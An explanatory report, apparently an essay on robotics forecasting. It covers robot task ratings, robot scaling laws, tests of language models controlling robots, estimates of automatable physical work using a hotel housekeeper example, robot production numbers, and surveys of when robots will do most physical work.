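| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Unmoved | Figure's robots made beds in unfamiliar homes, but as a company test |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Unmoved | Figure's robots sorted packages for many hours, but as a demonstration |
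| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Unmoved | Generalist's robot packed phones with 99% success, but with no test on new kinds of phone |
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Unmoved | Already at the highest stage |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production | Unmoved | Already at the highest stage |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Unclear | Embodied AI claims 98% on a factory cable task, but a PC case is more cramped |
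| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Unclear | One robot would have to do the dishes, put things away and wipe the surfaces |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Unclear | A robot would have to water varied plants without soaking the leaves |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Unclear | A robot would have to lift the bag out of its bin and close it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear | A robot would have to make pasta and salad and learn recipes from a few demonstrations |
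| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Unclear | A robot would have to use tools and fit parts of different shapes |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot | Unclear | Robots would need regular commercial service beyond a few mapped buildings |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Unclear | Robots would need regular commercial service beyond small zones |

The laundry rating depends on how much help Weave's robots get. Rivière and Denain allow occasional help, as with Amazon's Vulcan. If remote staff control Weave's robots for much of each load, laundry should stay at "validated in lab". Weave may also have started some of this work before February, in which case the change in rating is partly a correction of the old one.

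The bedroom rating shows that robots can improve a lot without moving up a stage. Figure's 67% success rate at making beds in unfamiliar homes is much stronger evidence than was available in February. But the next stage requires a real deployment, so the rating can't change until a company decides to offer the service. The ratings therefore depend on business decisions as well as on what robots can do.

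Of the four tasks that had room to move up and enough evidence to judge, one moved up in about ten months. Four tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and the eight unclear ones could change the result completely. Measuring success and speed repeatedly on the same tasks would track progress better than rating them by stage again.

### Does more data make progress predictable?

Figure and Generalist both claim to have found scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its developers add training data. Generalist's has the form

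L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants estimated from experiments. If α were 0.1, for example, eight times as much data would reduce the error by 19%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

The error in these formulas measures how far a model's predicted movements are from those in recordings that the developers kept out of training, not how often the robot fails. A model could predict almost all of a recording correctly and still close the gripper slightly too early. That mistake would barely change the average error, but the robot would drop the plate. A small reduction in the average error could also prevent many failures, if it comes at the right moments.

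Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that prediction error fell with more pretraining data on all 16 sets of tasks the company tested. GEN-0 had 270,000 hours of data by November 2025. In blind tests on real robots, average success also rose with the amount of pretraining data when the models had only 5.6 hours of data from the tasks. This is good evidence that the error is related to real performance, but Generalist gives a formula only for predicting the error, not the success rate.

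Generalist's experiments also show that adding data isn't always enough. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept getting better. The quality and diversity of the data mattered more than the amount.

Figure trained four models of the same size on different amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. According to 智东西, the company used the runs with less data to predict the error of the run with the most data before training it, and the prediction was off by 0.54%. Figure's better-known result, a reported rise from 9% to 56% success in unfamiliar homes, compares only no Index pretraining with full Index pretraining, so it can't show how success would rise with more data.

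Figure's *Introducing Index* says that people upload 4.9 years of video to the project every day and that the company is on a path to 100 times as much data. Figure tested the law over an eightfold range, or three doublings, and a hundredfold increase would add nearly seven more. The law may hold that far, but the experiment doesn't show that it will.

A forecaster also can't use one company's formula for another company's robot. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found similar laws for models that learn by imitation, but the constants depended heavily on the task, the model's design and the way it encodes its inputs. Other kinds of variety may help too. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained a walking policy on about 1,000 different robot bodies and found that training on more bodies improved its control of new ones. This result is for locomotion,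 which doesn't require picking up objects.

Data alone probably doesn't explain GEN-1's improvement. Generalist's dataset nearly doubled between GEN-0 and GEN-1, while failures on the three reported jobs fell by a factor of about 36. The company also changed its pretraining, let the model learn from practice and improved the software that runs it. A forecaster who credited the whole improvement to data would expect far too much from the next doubling.

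The next model improved in a different way, by learning tasks from much less data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports 59% average success on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after the model received a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data per task and very little further training, it reached 83%. These success rates aren't directly comparable with GEN-1's, because GEN-1 was tested on different tasks and had about an hour of robot data for each. If the result extends to longer jobs, companies could try robots on many more tasks at little cost, though making the robots reliable at each task would still take work.

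Some very optimistic extrapolations come from hopes for several kinds of data at once. Rintamaki suggested in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general-purpose reliability by the end of 2026, but admitted that the tests available to check this were primitive. In September, Figure's robots scored 56% on three chores they had trained for, well below 90%.

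### Do better language models make better robots?

Robots might also improve because general-purpose language models do. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics*. They connected several generations of Anthropic's Claude language models, and some competitors, to simulated robots and one real four-legged robot. The models could command the motors directly, write control programs, train a new policy or give instructions to an existing one.

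Newer models generally did better. Claude Opus 4 had a combined score of 0.115 across most of the tests, and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview had 0.389. But the results depended heavily on how the model controlled the robot. When models directly commanded a simulated arm in kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, they succeeded in between 0% and 5.5% of attempts.

In another test, the language model supervised a VLA called MolmoAct. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. This worked much better than direct control, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled MolmoAct too often when MolmoAct was right.

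The supervisors were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Several of the newer models had some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Three tasks is a small sample, but they may be a better test of what a language model can add than LIBERO's standard tasks, where a specialised policy is hard to improve on. Jiang and colleagues found that even a tiny model that ignores the instructions can score near the top on those standard tasks.

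More reasoning rarely helped, but a movable cursor that identified the object it pointed at and gave the object's distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the manipulation tasks from 6% to 32%. The models apparently had more trouble locating things than deciding what to do with them. On the real robot, one model headed for its target's reflection in a glass door until the researchers stopped it.

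Language models are also too slow to balance a legged robot in real time. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models chose direct commands. Real-time balance would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced fewer than one every two seconds. An arm fixed to a table can go much longer between commands, so language models may become useful for controlling such arms first.

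These results are already becoming outdated. *MotorMind* (2026) added supporting software to general vision-language models and reached 66.7% average success in one set of trials, with no training for the robot tasks. Raising the time limit from 450 to 900 seconds lowered success to 50%, so extra time did not reliably help. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has since matched or beaten specialised policies on many robot benchmarks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that an Anthropic model completed a set of robot tasks 20 times faster than an earlier human record, though Clark co-founded Anthropic.

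Language models could plausibly make robots improve suddenly, especially at planning and noticing mistakes. But we can't infer a doubling time for robots from the models' progress in software. A better planner can decide sooner that a plate belongs in the dishwasher, but the robot also needs a gripper that can hold a wet plate.

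## How do ratings of single tasks add up to whole kinds of physical work?

A rating covers only one task, so to estimate how much of a whole job robots could do, researchers list the job's tasks, judge which ones robots can do, and add up the time people spend on those. Recent estimates of the share of American working hours that robots could take over range from 0.3% to 34%, depending mostly on what the researchers assume about the robots' surroundings and cost.

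### How two American sources describe work

Most of these studies start with O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes about 900 occupations using some 19,000 short task statements. It also rates each occupation on 52 abilities, such as finger dexterity, depth perception and stamina. Each ability gets one rating for its importance to the job and another for the level the job requires.

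O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how many minutes they spend on it, so researchers have to estimate the time. Its task statements also leave out details that a human reader can fill in. For example, a statement about changing bed linen omits whether the bed stands against a wall, which could determine whether a robot can reach the far corner.

The Occupational Requirements Survey supplies some of the missing detail. In it, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers what their jobs physically require, including how long workers stand, how much they lift, and whether they crouch, climb ladders or work outdoors. The answers help to rule robots out, since a robot that can lift only five kilograms can't take over a job that regularly involves lifting twenty. The survey also records roughly how much of the workday lifting takes up, but it doesn't break jobs into tasks, so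 it can't show whether workers are lifting boxes, patients or bags of cement.

### Who decides what robots can do

Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, estimated for the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours, with software "agents" doing 44% and robots 13%. Physical work makes up 35% of hours in their data, so robots could do a little over a third of it. "Robots" here means any machine that does physical work, not only autonomous robots. Experts made these judgements by comparing what machines can do, including in laboratories, with the proficiency each activity requires. The less cautious of the two scenarios raises the total from 57% to 65%.

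Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, estimating that robots can do three-quarters of physical work, or 34% of all working hours. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to help judge the O*NET tasks, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. They sorted the tasks by how controlled a robot's surroundings would need to be. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that robots can't do 26.3% of the physical work at all, and can do another 49.8% only in places built for them, such as assembly lines.

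That leaves about 24% of physical work that robots could do in less controlled places, such as ordinary warehouses and streets. Anthropic counts 46% of all hours as physical, so this is about 11% of working hours, close to McKinsey's 13%. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies define physical work differently. Still, most of Anthropic's 34% depends on somebody building a suitable workplace.

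Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, rated abilities instead of tasks. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over terrain, and had a language model score how closely each one relates to each of the 52 O*NET abilities. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average:

exposure = Σ(R × I × L) / Σ(I × L)

For each ability, R is the total of its scores across the 16 capabilities, I is its importance to the occupation, and L is the level the occupation requires. The researchers then rescale the results so that the average occupation scores zero.

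Sartor and colleagues told the model to assume that the robot already has each capability, so a high score doesn't mean that robots can do the job now. Hand sewers rank third out of 774 occupations, although robots still have trouble with cloth. Installation and repair jobs also score far above average, but Anthropic finds that today's robots can do little of the work in general repair. Both results can be right, because Sartor and colleagues measure which jobs would be affected if robots became good at the things engineers are working on.

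| Study | What it rates | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | Work activities, counting laboratory technology | Experts | Robots could do 13% of US hours |
| Anthropic | O*NET tasks, by the setting the robot needs | Researchers using Claude | Robots could do 34% of US hours, mostly in limited settings |
| Sartor and colleagues | O*NET abilities | GPT-OSS-20B, a language model | A ranking of occupations, with no share of hours |

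Rivière and Denain examined the evidence for each of their fourteen tasks, which make up less than a thousandth of O*NET's list. Language models make it practical to rate thousands of tasks. In 2025, *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* used GPT-4o to rate 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations for automation by robots, machines and computers. The scores agreed well with older measures based on routine work and automation patents.

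When Sartor and colleagues repeated their scoring with a second language model, the two sets of occupation scores had a correlation of 0.98. This agreement supports the order of the occupations more than the size of the scores. Their small survey of people suggested that a model can put items in the right order and still score them all too high or too low, so they tell readers to treat their index only as a ranking. The same problem would be more serious for a study like Anthropic's, because a share of hours depends on the size of the ratings and not just their order. With 19,000 tasks, random mistakes mostly cancel out, but if robot videos lead a model to slightly overestimate robots, its ratings will be too high on every task.

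In Anthropic's one check against history, jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in wages and employment over the past 50 years than other jobs. This is some evidence that the index identifies the right jobs, though trade and other machines may have affected the same ones. Anthropic also estimates that the physical work robots can't do has shrunk by about 2% a year. At that pace, it would halve in about 34 years.

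Experts' judgements also depend on how they picture the task. Yee and colleagues give cooks as an example of a job that robots could mostly do, whereas Rivière and Denain put cooking simple meals at their lowest stage. A cook who grills prepared burgers all day has the same job title as one who makes whatever is on the menu, but a robot could replace the burger cook much sooner.

### A hotel housekeeper's day

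A single hotel job shows how much the method of combining task ratings matters. The shares of time in this table are assumptions, and the stages are a rough application of Epoch's five stages to hotel work.

| Task | Share of time | Stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the linen and make the bed | 25% | Significant limits in lab | Figure's robots arranged duvets and pillows but did not change sheets |
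| Clean the bathroom | 25% | Significant limits in lab | Robots wipe flat surfaces, but toilets and showers need scrubbing in awkward places |
| Vacuum the floor | 12% | Production | Companies already sell robots that do this |
| Dust and wipe the furniture | 10% | Significant limits in lab | Guests leave their belongings in the way |
| Move linen and supplies between floors | 10% | Pilot | Hospital robots already change floors |
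| Put out towels, soap and coffee | 8% | Validated in lab | Robots can place familiar objects, even in unfamiliar bedrooms |
| Empty the bins | 5% | Significant limits in lab | Robots had not lifted the bag out of an indoor bin by February 2026 |
| Check for damage and help guests | 5% | Early research | The requests are too varied for current robots |

If the hotel can give each task to a different machine, the automated share is the total time for the tasks that robots can do:

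automated share = Σ(w × a)

Here w is a task's share of the time, and a is 1 if robots can do the task and 0 if they can't. Counting only tasks in production gives 12%. Adding pilots raises the share to 22%, and adding tasks validated in the laboratory raises it to 30%. Adding everything that robots have partly done in a laboratory would raise it to 95%.

One doubtful rating can also change the total a lot. Rating Figure's 67% success at making beds as "validated in lab" would raise the total from 30% to 55%.

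Suppose the hotel uses robots for the two tasks that have reached production or pilots. With ten housekeepers working eight-hour shifts, the robots would take over 17.6 of the 80 hours, leaving enough work for 7.8 housekeepers, or eight in practice. If the remaining staff had to spend another 4 hours (5% of the original 80) carrying the vacuum cleaner between rooms and freeing it from curtain cords, the hotel would need nine. A small hotel with four housekeepers would still need four, unless it could offer one of them shorter hours.

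If one robot has to do the whole job, the share falls to zero, because no robot can do all eight tasks. It stays at zero until a robot can do the hardest task.

A single task can also keep a person on site. If robots could do everything except check for damage and help guests, only four hours of work a day would remain in the ten-person hotel. But if a guest might need help at any time during the shift, somebody would have to be there for all eight hours, so robots would save 90% of the working hours rather than 95%. In a guesthouse with one housekeeper, they would save none, unless the receptionist could help guests instead.

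### Replacing a task and replacing a worker

Real cost estimates show the same difference between jobs made up mostly of one kind of task and other jobs. According to Anthropic, robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of work. Hand packers are among the few workers affected. 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that robots can do 97% of their work. El Español puts the yearly cost at $45,400 for the robot and $49,000 for the person.

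Welders' work is more mixed. A robot with a camera can weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the results. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Many factories instead have robots weld while people do the rest, which can save money even where full replacement would be far too expensive.

Cleaning also looks expensive to automate. El Español reports that automating the work of welders, cleaners and dishwashers would cost between 3.8 and almost six times as much as employing people, and Dagens PS reports that cleaning robots are often slower and limited to certain steps. The hotel might therefore leave some of its 22% to people even though robots could do it.

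### Changing the workplace

This section has so far treated the housekeeper's list of tasks as fixed, but machines have often taken over work by changing how it is done. A dishwasher sprays plates with hot water inside a closed box instead of rubbing them with a sponge, and manufacturers now make plates that can survive this. Anyone who had rated machines on "scrub a plate" would have missed the dishwasher.

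A hotel could change its rooms in similar ways. Wall-mounted dispensers would remove most of the work of putting out soap. A bathroom with waterproof walls and a floor drain might suit a robot that sprays everything. Some changes, such as cleaning a room only when the guest asks, would save labour without any robot.

Dagens PS contrasts a robot working in an adapted warehouse with one filling shop shelves. Both move goods, but filling shelves is harder. A retailer could avoid that job by delivering straight from the warehouse. Shelf-filling would then disappear before any robot could do it, but someone would have to pick each order, which customers in a shop do for free.

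Task lists can therefore understate what robots could replace. They can also overstate it, because Anthropic estimates that about half of physical work could be done by robots only in places built for them, and many of those places may never be built. Market Business News reports that even BMW's car factory, which already had many robots, added partitions for its humanoid pilot.

Whether rebuilding a workplace for robots is worthwhile depends on how much work happens there. Suppose refitting a hotel bathroom for a robot costs $3,000 and saves ten minutes of cleaning on 300 days a year. At $20 an hour, the refit saves $1,000 a year and pays for itself in three years, ignoring the cost of the robot. If it saves only two minutes a day, it takes 15 years to pay for itself. A packing station in a warehouse is in use all day, so a similar expense there could pay for itself much sooner. New hotels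 can be designed for robots from the start, but the old ones will stay in use for decades.

Yee and colleagues also expect the largest gains from redesigning whole workflows instead of automating separate tasks. They warn that adoption may take decades and point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread.

### How many robots there are

Even if robots could do a job cheaply, enough of them would have to be built. Factories have a record five million industrial robots, but nearly all of the growth is in a few countries. China installed 354,000 of the roughly 600,000 new robots in 2025, and the United States installed 38,400, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics says that the total stock grew by 9%, or roughly 420,000 robots, so about 180,000 of the new ones replaced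 robots that went out of use.

Humanoids are still rare. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* cites the federation's estimate that companies sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, about one for every 86 new industrial robots. Some of these humanoids collect training data instead of doing a job, and carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten each.

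The data from Sartor and colleagues include about 34 million American workers in six job families with high exposure to robots: transport, production, construction, repair, building maintenance and farming. Replacing each worker with one robot would take 57 years at the 2025 rate of production, even if every industrial robot made worldwide went to these jobs. If each robot lasted ten years, maintaining a fleet of 34 million would also take 3.4 million replacements a year, more than five times the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. The federation expects installations to reach only 806,000 in 2029.

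One robot per worker is a crude assumption. A robot that works two shifts could replace two people, and a slow one might do half of one person's work. The count of industrial robots also leaves out self-driving taxis and most of the vehicles that move goods around warehouses. But these corrections would have to be very large to close the gap.

Production could grow much faster than it has. Bank of America forecasts about 90,000 humanoid deliveries in 2026, though its figure may include kinds of humanoid that the federation's 7,000 leaves out. If production started at 90,000 and doubled every year, factories would have made more than 34 million humanoids by the end of 2034. In 2034 alone they would have to make 23 million, about a quarter of the world's current annual output of motor vehicles.

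The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Anthropic assumes that robot prices will keep falling by about 3% a year, and estimates that robots would then be cost-competitive for 10% of work after 40 years. At 3% a year, prices would fall by about 70% over those 40 years, slightly less than Unitree's average price fell in two years.

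That doesn't shorten the 40 years to two. An average price can fall because a company sells more of its small, cheap models. Yee and colleagues put the price of advanced humanoids that are safe to work near people at $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States, and think it would have to drop to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale adoption. The price of the machine is also only part of the cost of using it. If it made up 40% of the total, a 72% price cut would lower the total by only 29%. Anthropic's estimates, reported by 최, suggest that a cut of roughly that size might change little. If robots became 20% cheaper, the share of working hours for which they were cost-competitive would rise from 0.3% to 0.8%.

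## When do forecasters expect robots to do most physical work?

Few surveys ask directly when robots will do most physical work. Most ask about a single milestone, such as folding laundry, or about all human work, so a date for "most physical work" has to come from forecasts of related events.

The largest set of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The survey covered 39 tasks, four of which required a robot. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main forecast dates, based on 1,580 respondents.

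The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about household robots, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* and *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). Scientific American also reports dates given by Holson and by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

| Event | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
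|---|---|---|---|
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | AI researchers | 2023 | 50% within ten years |
| A robot builds any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | AI researchers | 2023 | 50% within ten years |
| A two-legged robot beats the fastest people over 5 km of city streets | AI researchers | 2023 | 50% within ten years |
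| A robot installs the wiring in a new house | AI researchers | 2023 | 50% by 2040 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |
| A general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video costs under $20,000 | 112 people on Metaculus | July 2026 | 74% before 2030 |
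| Humanoids sold for housework before 2031 | 23 people on Metaculus | October 2025 | 3.47 million |
| Home robots | Holson | 2026 | At least six years away |
| First profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | Brooks | September 2025 | More than ten years away |

### What the survey dates mean

In the AI Impacts survey, a task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Paid service usually comes much later. For earlier tasks that reached the market, the lag was typically 5 to 15 years. With the same lag, if robots could first wire a house in 2040, customers could first hire one to do it between about 2045 and 2055.

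The wording of the survey's questions strongly affects the dates. Some respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others named the probability for a given year. In the 2023 survey, forecasts for machines that can do every task reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who named years, and after 34 years among those who named probabilities. Grace and colleagues give the two groups equal weight because they don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

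The 56-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is even harder to explain. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Grace and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that respondents think of physical work only when asked about occupations. If so, the occupation forecast of 2098 would be the better guide to robots. But the survey also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science. These fields don't depend much on strength or dexterity, so physical difficulty probably isn't the main reason for the gap.

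The AI researchers in these surveys also may not be experts on robots. Portfolio notes that the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented and that the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

### Forecasts that leave robots out

Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) say little about robots because they exclude physical jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation", at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet this definition even if no robot could do a simple chore such as washing a pan. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI, so defined, existed. Assuming this happens, the median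 year was 2050.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected machines to be capable of every task, including physical ones, by 2042. That is eight years before the panel's date for non-physical tasks, so the survey doesn't support treating 2050 as the earliest date for physical work, even though robots would presumably come after office software. The two groups evidently disagree about AI in general, so the difference between their dates doesn't measure how much longer robots will take.

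To qualify under Metaculus' question about the "first general AI system", a system must be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robot hardware. This makes the question only slightly more relevant to physical work than most AGI forecasts, because a robot could pass this test by building one model slowly on a clean table, and the system must also meet several conditions unrelated to robots.

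### Forecasts of sales and jobs

Metaculus' estimate of 3.47 million home humanoids is ambitious. Sales would have to more than double every year through 2030 to reach it, even if all of the roughly 90,000 humanoids that Bank of America expects companies to deliver in 2026 went to homes. An earlier round of the question closed in November 2024 with a median of 4.7 million from 17 forecasters, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 1.6 to 11.3 million. With so few forecasters, the fall to 3.47 million could easily be due to chance.

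By contrast, the forecast for a cheap robot that learns from video rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The main uncertainty is probably whether a robot on sale will be able to learn from video, since several robots already cost less than $20,000. The question's title includes no standard for how reliably the robot must then do the task, so one that learned to load a dishwasher but broke one plate in ten might count.

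Bank of America also projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060. Reaching that number from 90,000 would take about 15 doublings, or one every 27 months for 34 years, so the projection depends more on growth lasting that long than on it being unusually fast. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank acknowledges technical, regulatory and economic hurdles that no forecast can fully capture.

The number of robots limits how much work they can take over, though it doesn't predict how much they will do. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which forecasts employment in those jobs up to 2035, one professional forecaster points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots", whatever the robots can do. Another commenter calls a near-term effect almost inevitable.

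### How earlier forecasts have done

In the 2016 edition of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that robots would match a shop employee at folding laundry by about 2022. In 2026 DYNA's robot folded even napkins at only about 60% of human speed. The forecast was probably at least four years too early, but this is hard to confirm because the milestone counts as met once a leading laboratory could do the task by devoting a year to it, even if none chooses to.

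The deadlines for later forecasts of the same event have not yet passed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 16 researchers, asked in 2019, gave a median 55% chance that robots would reach the laundry milestone within ten years, but a quarter of them answered 27% or less and a quarter 90% or more. For LEGO, the median of 22 researchers was 58%. Four others, who were asked to name a year instead, gave even odds by about 2027. The groups were small and their answers varied widely, so the results show mainly that the researchers had no shared view.

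The street race may be the first of the four robot milestones to be reached. The robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing would finish 5 km in under seven and a half minutes at that pace, while the fastest people take nearly 13. It could run 40% slower and still win, as long as its battery and motors lasted and it could handle corners and kerbs. Heat is a problem for some humanoids. According to Understanding AI, operators of Unitree's popular G1 get 5 to 15 minutes of work out of it before it has to cool down for ten.

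A survey in 2020 and 2021 asked another expert panel what share of the time people spend on each household task could be automated. The panel's answer for washing dishes was 47% within ten years. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* rightly calls the question confusing. The panel might have meant that robots would do about half the steps, or that they would do the whole job in about half of homes, so even in 2031 it will be hard to tell whether the panel was right.

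Brooks has a better record than most, partly because of how he forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every January since. Many of them give a "no earlier than" date, so they can fail only if something happens too soon. He predicted a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home no earlier than 2026, an affordable product no earlier than 2035, and general availability of dexterous robot hands no earlier than 2030. No robot has clearly beaten any of these dates, but a forecaster who gave 2100 for every prediction would have done just as well so far. Brooks's dates are more informative than that because some of them are close.

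His rule of thumb is also open to challenge. Understanding AI quotes him as writing in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology reach deployed robots less than ten years after a lab demonstration. But warehouse picking took at most five years to go from Amazon's first contest to paid work.

Companies, by contrast, have been too optimistic, as they were about self-driving cars. In July 2024 Musk said that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoids working in its own factories in 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, was not yet doing a material amount of work there. 1X planned to deliver its first home robots in 2026, but apparently had not done so by November. In March 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that humanoids would be widely used in "a few years" rather than five, so his forecast will be wrong if they are not widely used by early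 2030.

Holson made the opposite mistake. He told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but that after Physical Intelligence had done most of his challenges within months, he thought they were at least six years away. He explained that he had expected a long wait before a robot could do anything useful in a home, even as a demonstration, and the wait was short. He did not revise his view that it takes years to get from a video to a product, so his new estimate is roughly the old one without the wait for a demonstration.

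There are only a few of these cases, and people tend to remember the most embarrassing forecasts. Still, they suggest that experts can expect demonstrations later than they happen, while companies expect products sooner than they arrive. Holson's new date is more credible than his old one because it no longer depends on guessing when the demonstrations will come.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg thinks that robots lack the data that made language models so capable. He estimates that collecting as much data for robots as language models had would take 100,000 years at the current rate (Brumfiel, 2025, *ChatGPT can help write an essay*).

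The number appears to be a reading time. Suppose that a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which is about 11 trillion words. For someone who reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping,

years = 11.25 trillion / (240 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 89,000

The estimate then treats an hour of robot data as equivalent to an hour of reading. One person teleoperating one robot day and night would need about 100,000 years to record that many hours.

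Companies can collect data with many robots at once. The target is about 876 million hours, and Generalist had roughly 500,000 by April 2026. At its pace over the preceding five months, the company would need about 1,600 years to reach the target, but if it doubled its rate of collection every year, it would need about 11. It is unclear whether companies can afford to keep doubling. The extra hours may also add little if they are repetitive, since a robot that folds the same towel for 1,000 hours learns little in the last 900.

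Hours may also be the wrong unit. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have trained on. By Goldberg's measure, the child has four years of experience, which falls short of 100,000 years by a factor of 25,000. Yet many four-year-olds can put their toys in a basket. This shows that robots don't necessarily need 100,000 years of experience to be useful, though it doesn't prove that they can learn as quickly as children, who inherit a great deal from evolution.

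Goldberg's more serious objection is to the kind of data. He told the University of California's news site that a video of a person doing something doesn't record the detailed motions, and that recovering three-dimensional movement from flat images is generally very hard. Brooks adds that dexterity depends on touch. A person can find one shirt in a packed gym bag just by feeling the cloth, but a video of the bag would contain almost nothing a robot could use to learn this.

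Robots have already done some things that should be impossible if either objection were completely right. Pretraining on videos of people made Figure's robots much more successful in unfamiliar homes, and Physical Intelligence's robot used a key and spread peanut butter with cameras instead of force sensors. But in both of those tasks the camera had a good view of what the gripper was doing, so the argument about touch remains strong for work inside a bag, behind a washing machine or under a car.

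### Where more data could come from

Video from people is the cheapest source of data. Figure says that its Index project receives 4.9 years of video a day. At that rate, it would take about 56 years to collect 100,000 years of video, or under six if the rate rose tenfold.

Simulation can produce data faster still. Pulkit Agrawal, a robotics researcher at MIT, told Brumfiel that three hours of simulation can produce 100 days of data, which is 800 times real time. About 125 such simulations running side by side would produce 100,000 years of data in one year. Goldberg replies that no simulator can accurately model manipulation. Researchers in Switzerland used simulation to train a drone that at least sometimes beat a skilled human pilot on an indoor course, but wind, rain or sunlight could disrupt its flight because the simulator had not included them. Handling cloth or food involves many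 more such details than flying. Simulation is therefore likely to help most with walking and balance, where robots are already best.

Robots at work could supply data with neither weakness, because they would record real motions and real contact. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would produce 73 million hours of data a year and reach the total in 12 years. But it is difficult to get 10,000 customers to buy robots that have not yet learned enough to be useful. Chelsea Finn, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, also expects robots to learn by practising on their own, which needs fewer human operators but still needs the robots.

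Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, has one way around the difficulty. Customers pay for its machines, which only sort packages, and the machines produce data as they work. A neural network chooses where to grip each parcel, and conventional programming moves the arm. Goldberg says the newest version drops far fewer packages, but he admits that it could not handle a pile of clothes.

Matthew Johnson-Roberson of Carnegie Mellon University doubts that data is the main problem. He argues that a language model has to predict the next word, whereas a robot has to deal with movement through space and time, and that researchers may need a better way to represent that movement before more data helps. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) expects the speed of progress to depend both on high-quality data and on combining pretrained models, simulation and an understanding of the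 physical world.

### Could AI speed up robotics itself?

Another argument is that robots face a large gap, but people won't have to close it. Once AI systems can do most research and engineering, they could design better hands, write better simulators and find ways to learn from less data. Robots could then help build more robots, which would do more work and collect more data. Some researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. If they are right, AGI forecasts that exclude physical jobs are still relevant to physical work, because robotics research is largely a non-physical job.

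How much research would speed up depends on how much of it AI can accelerate. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

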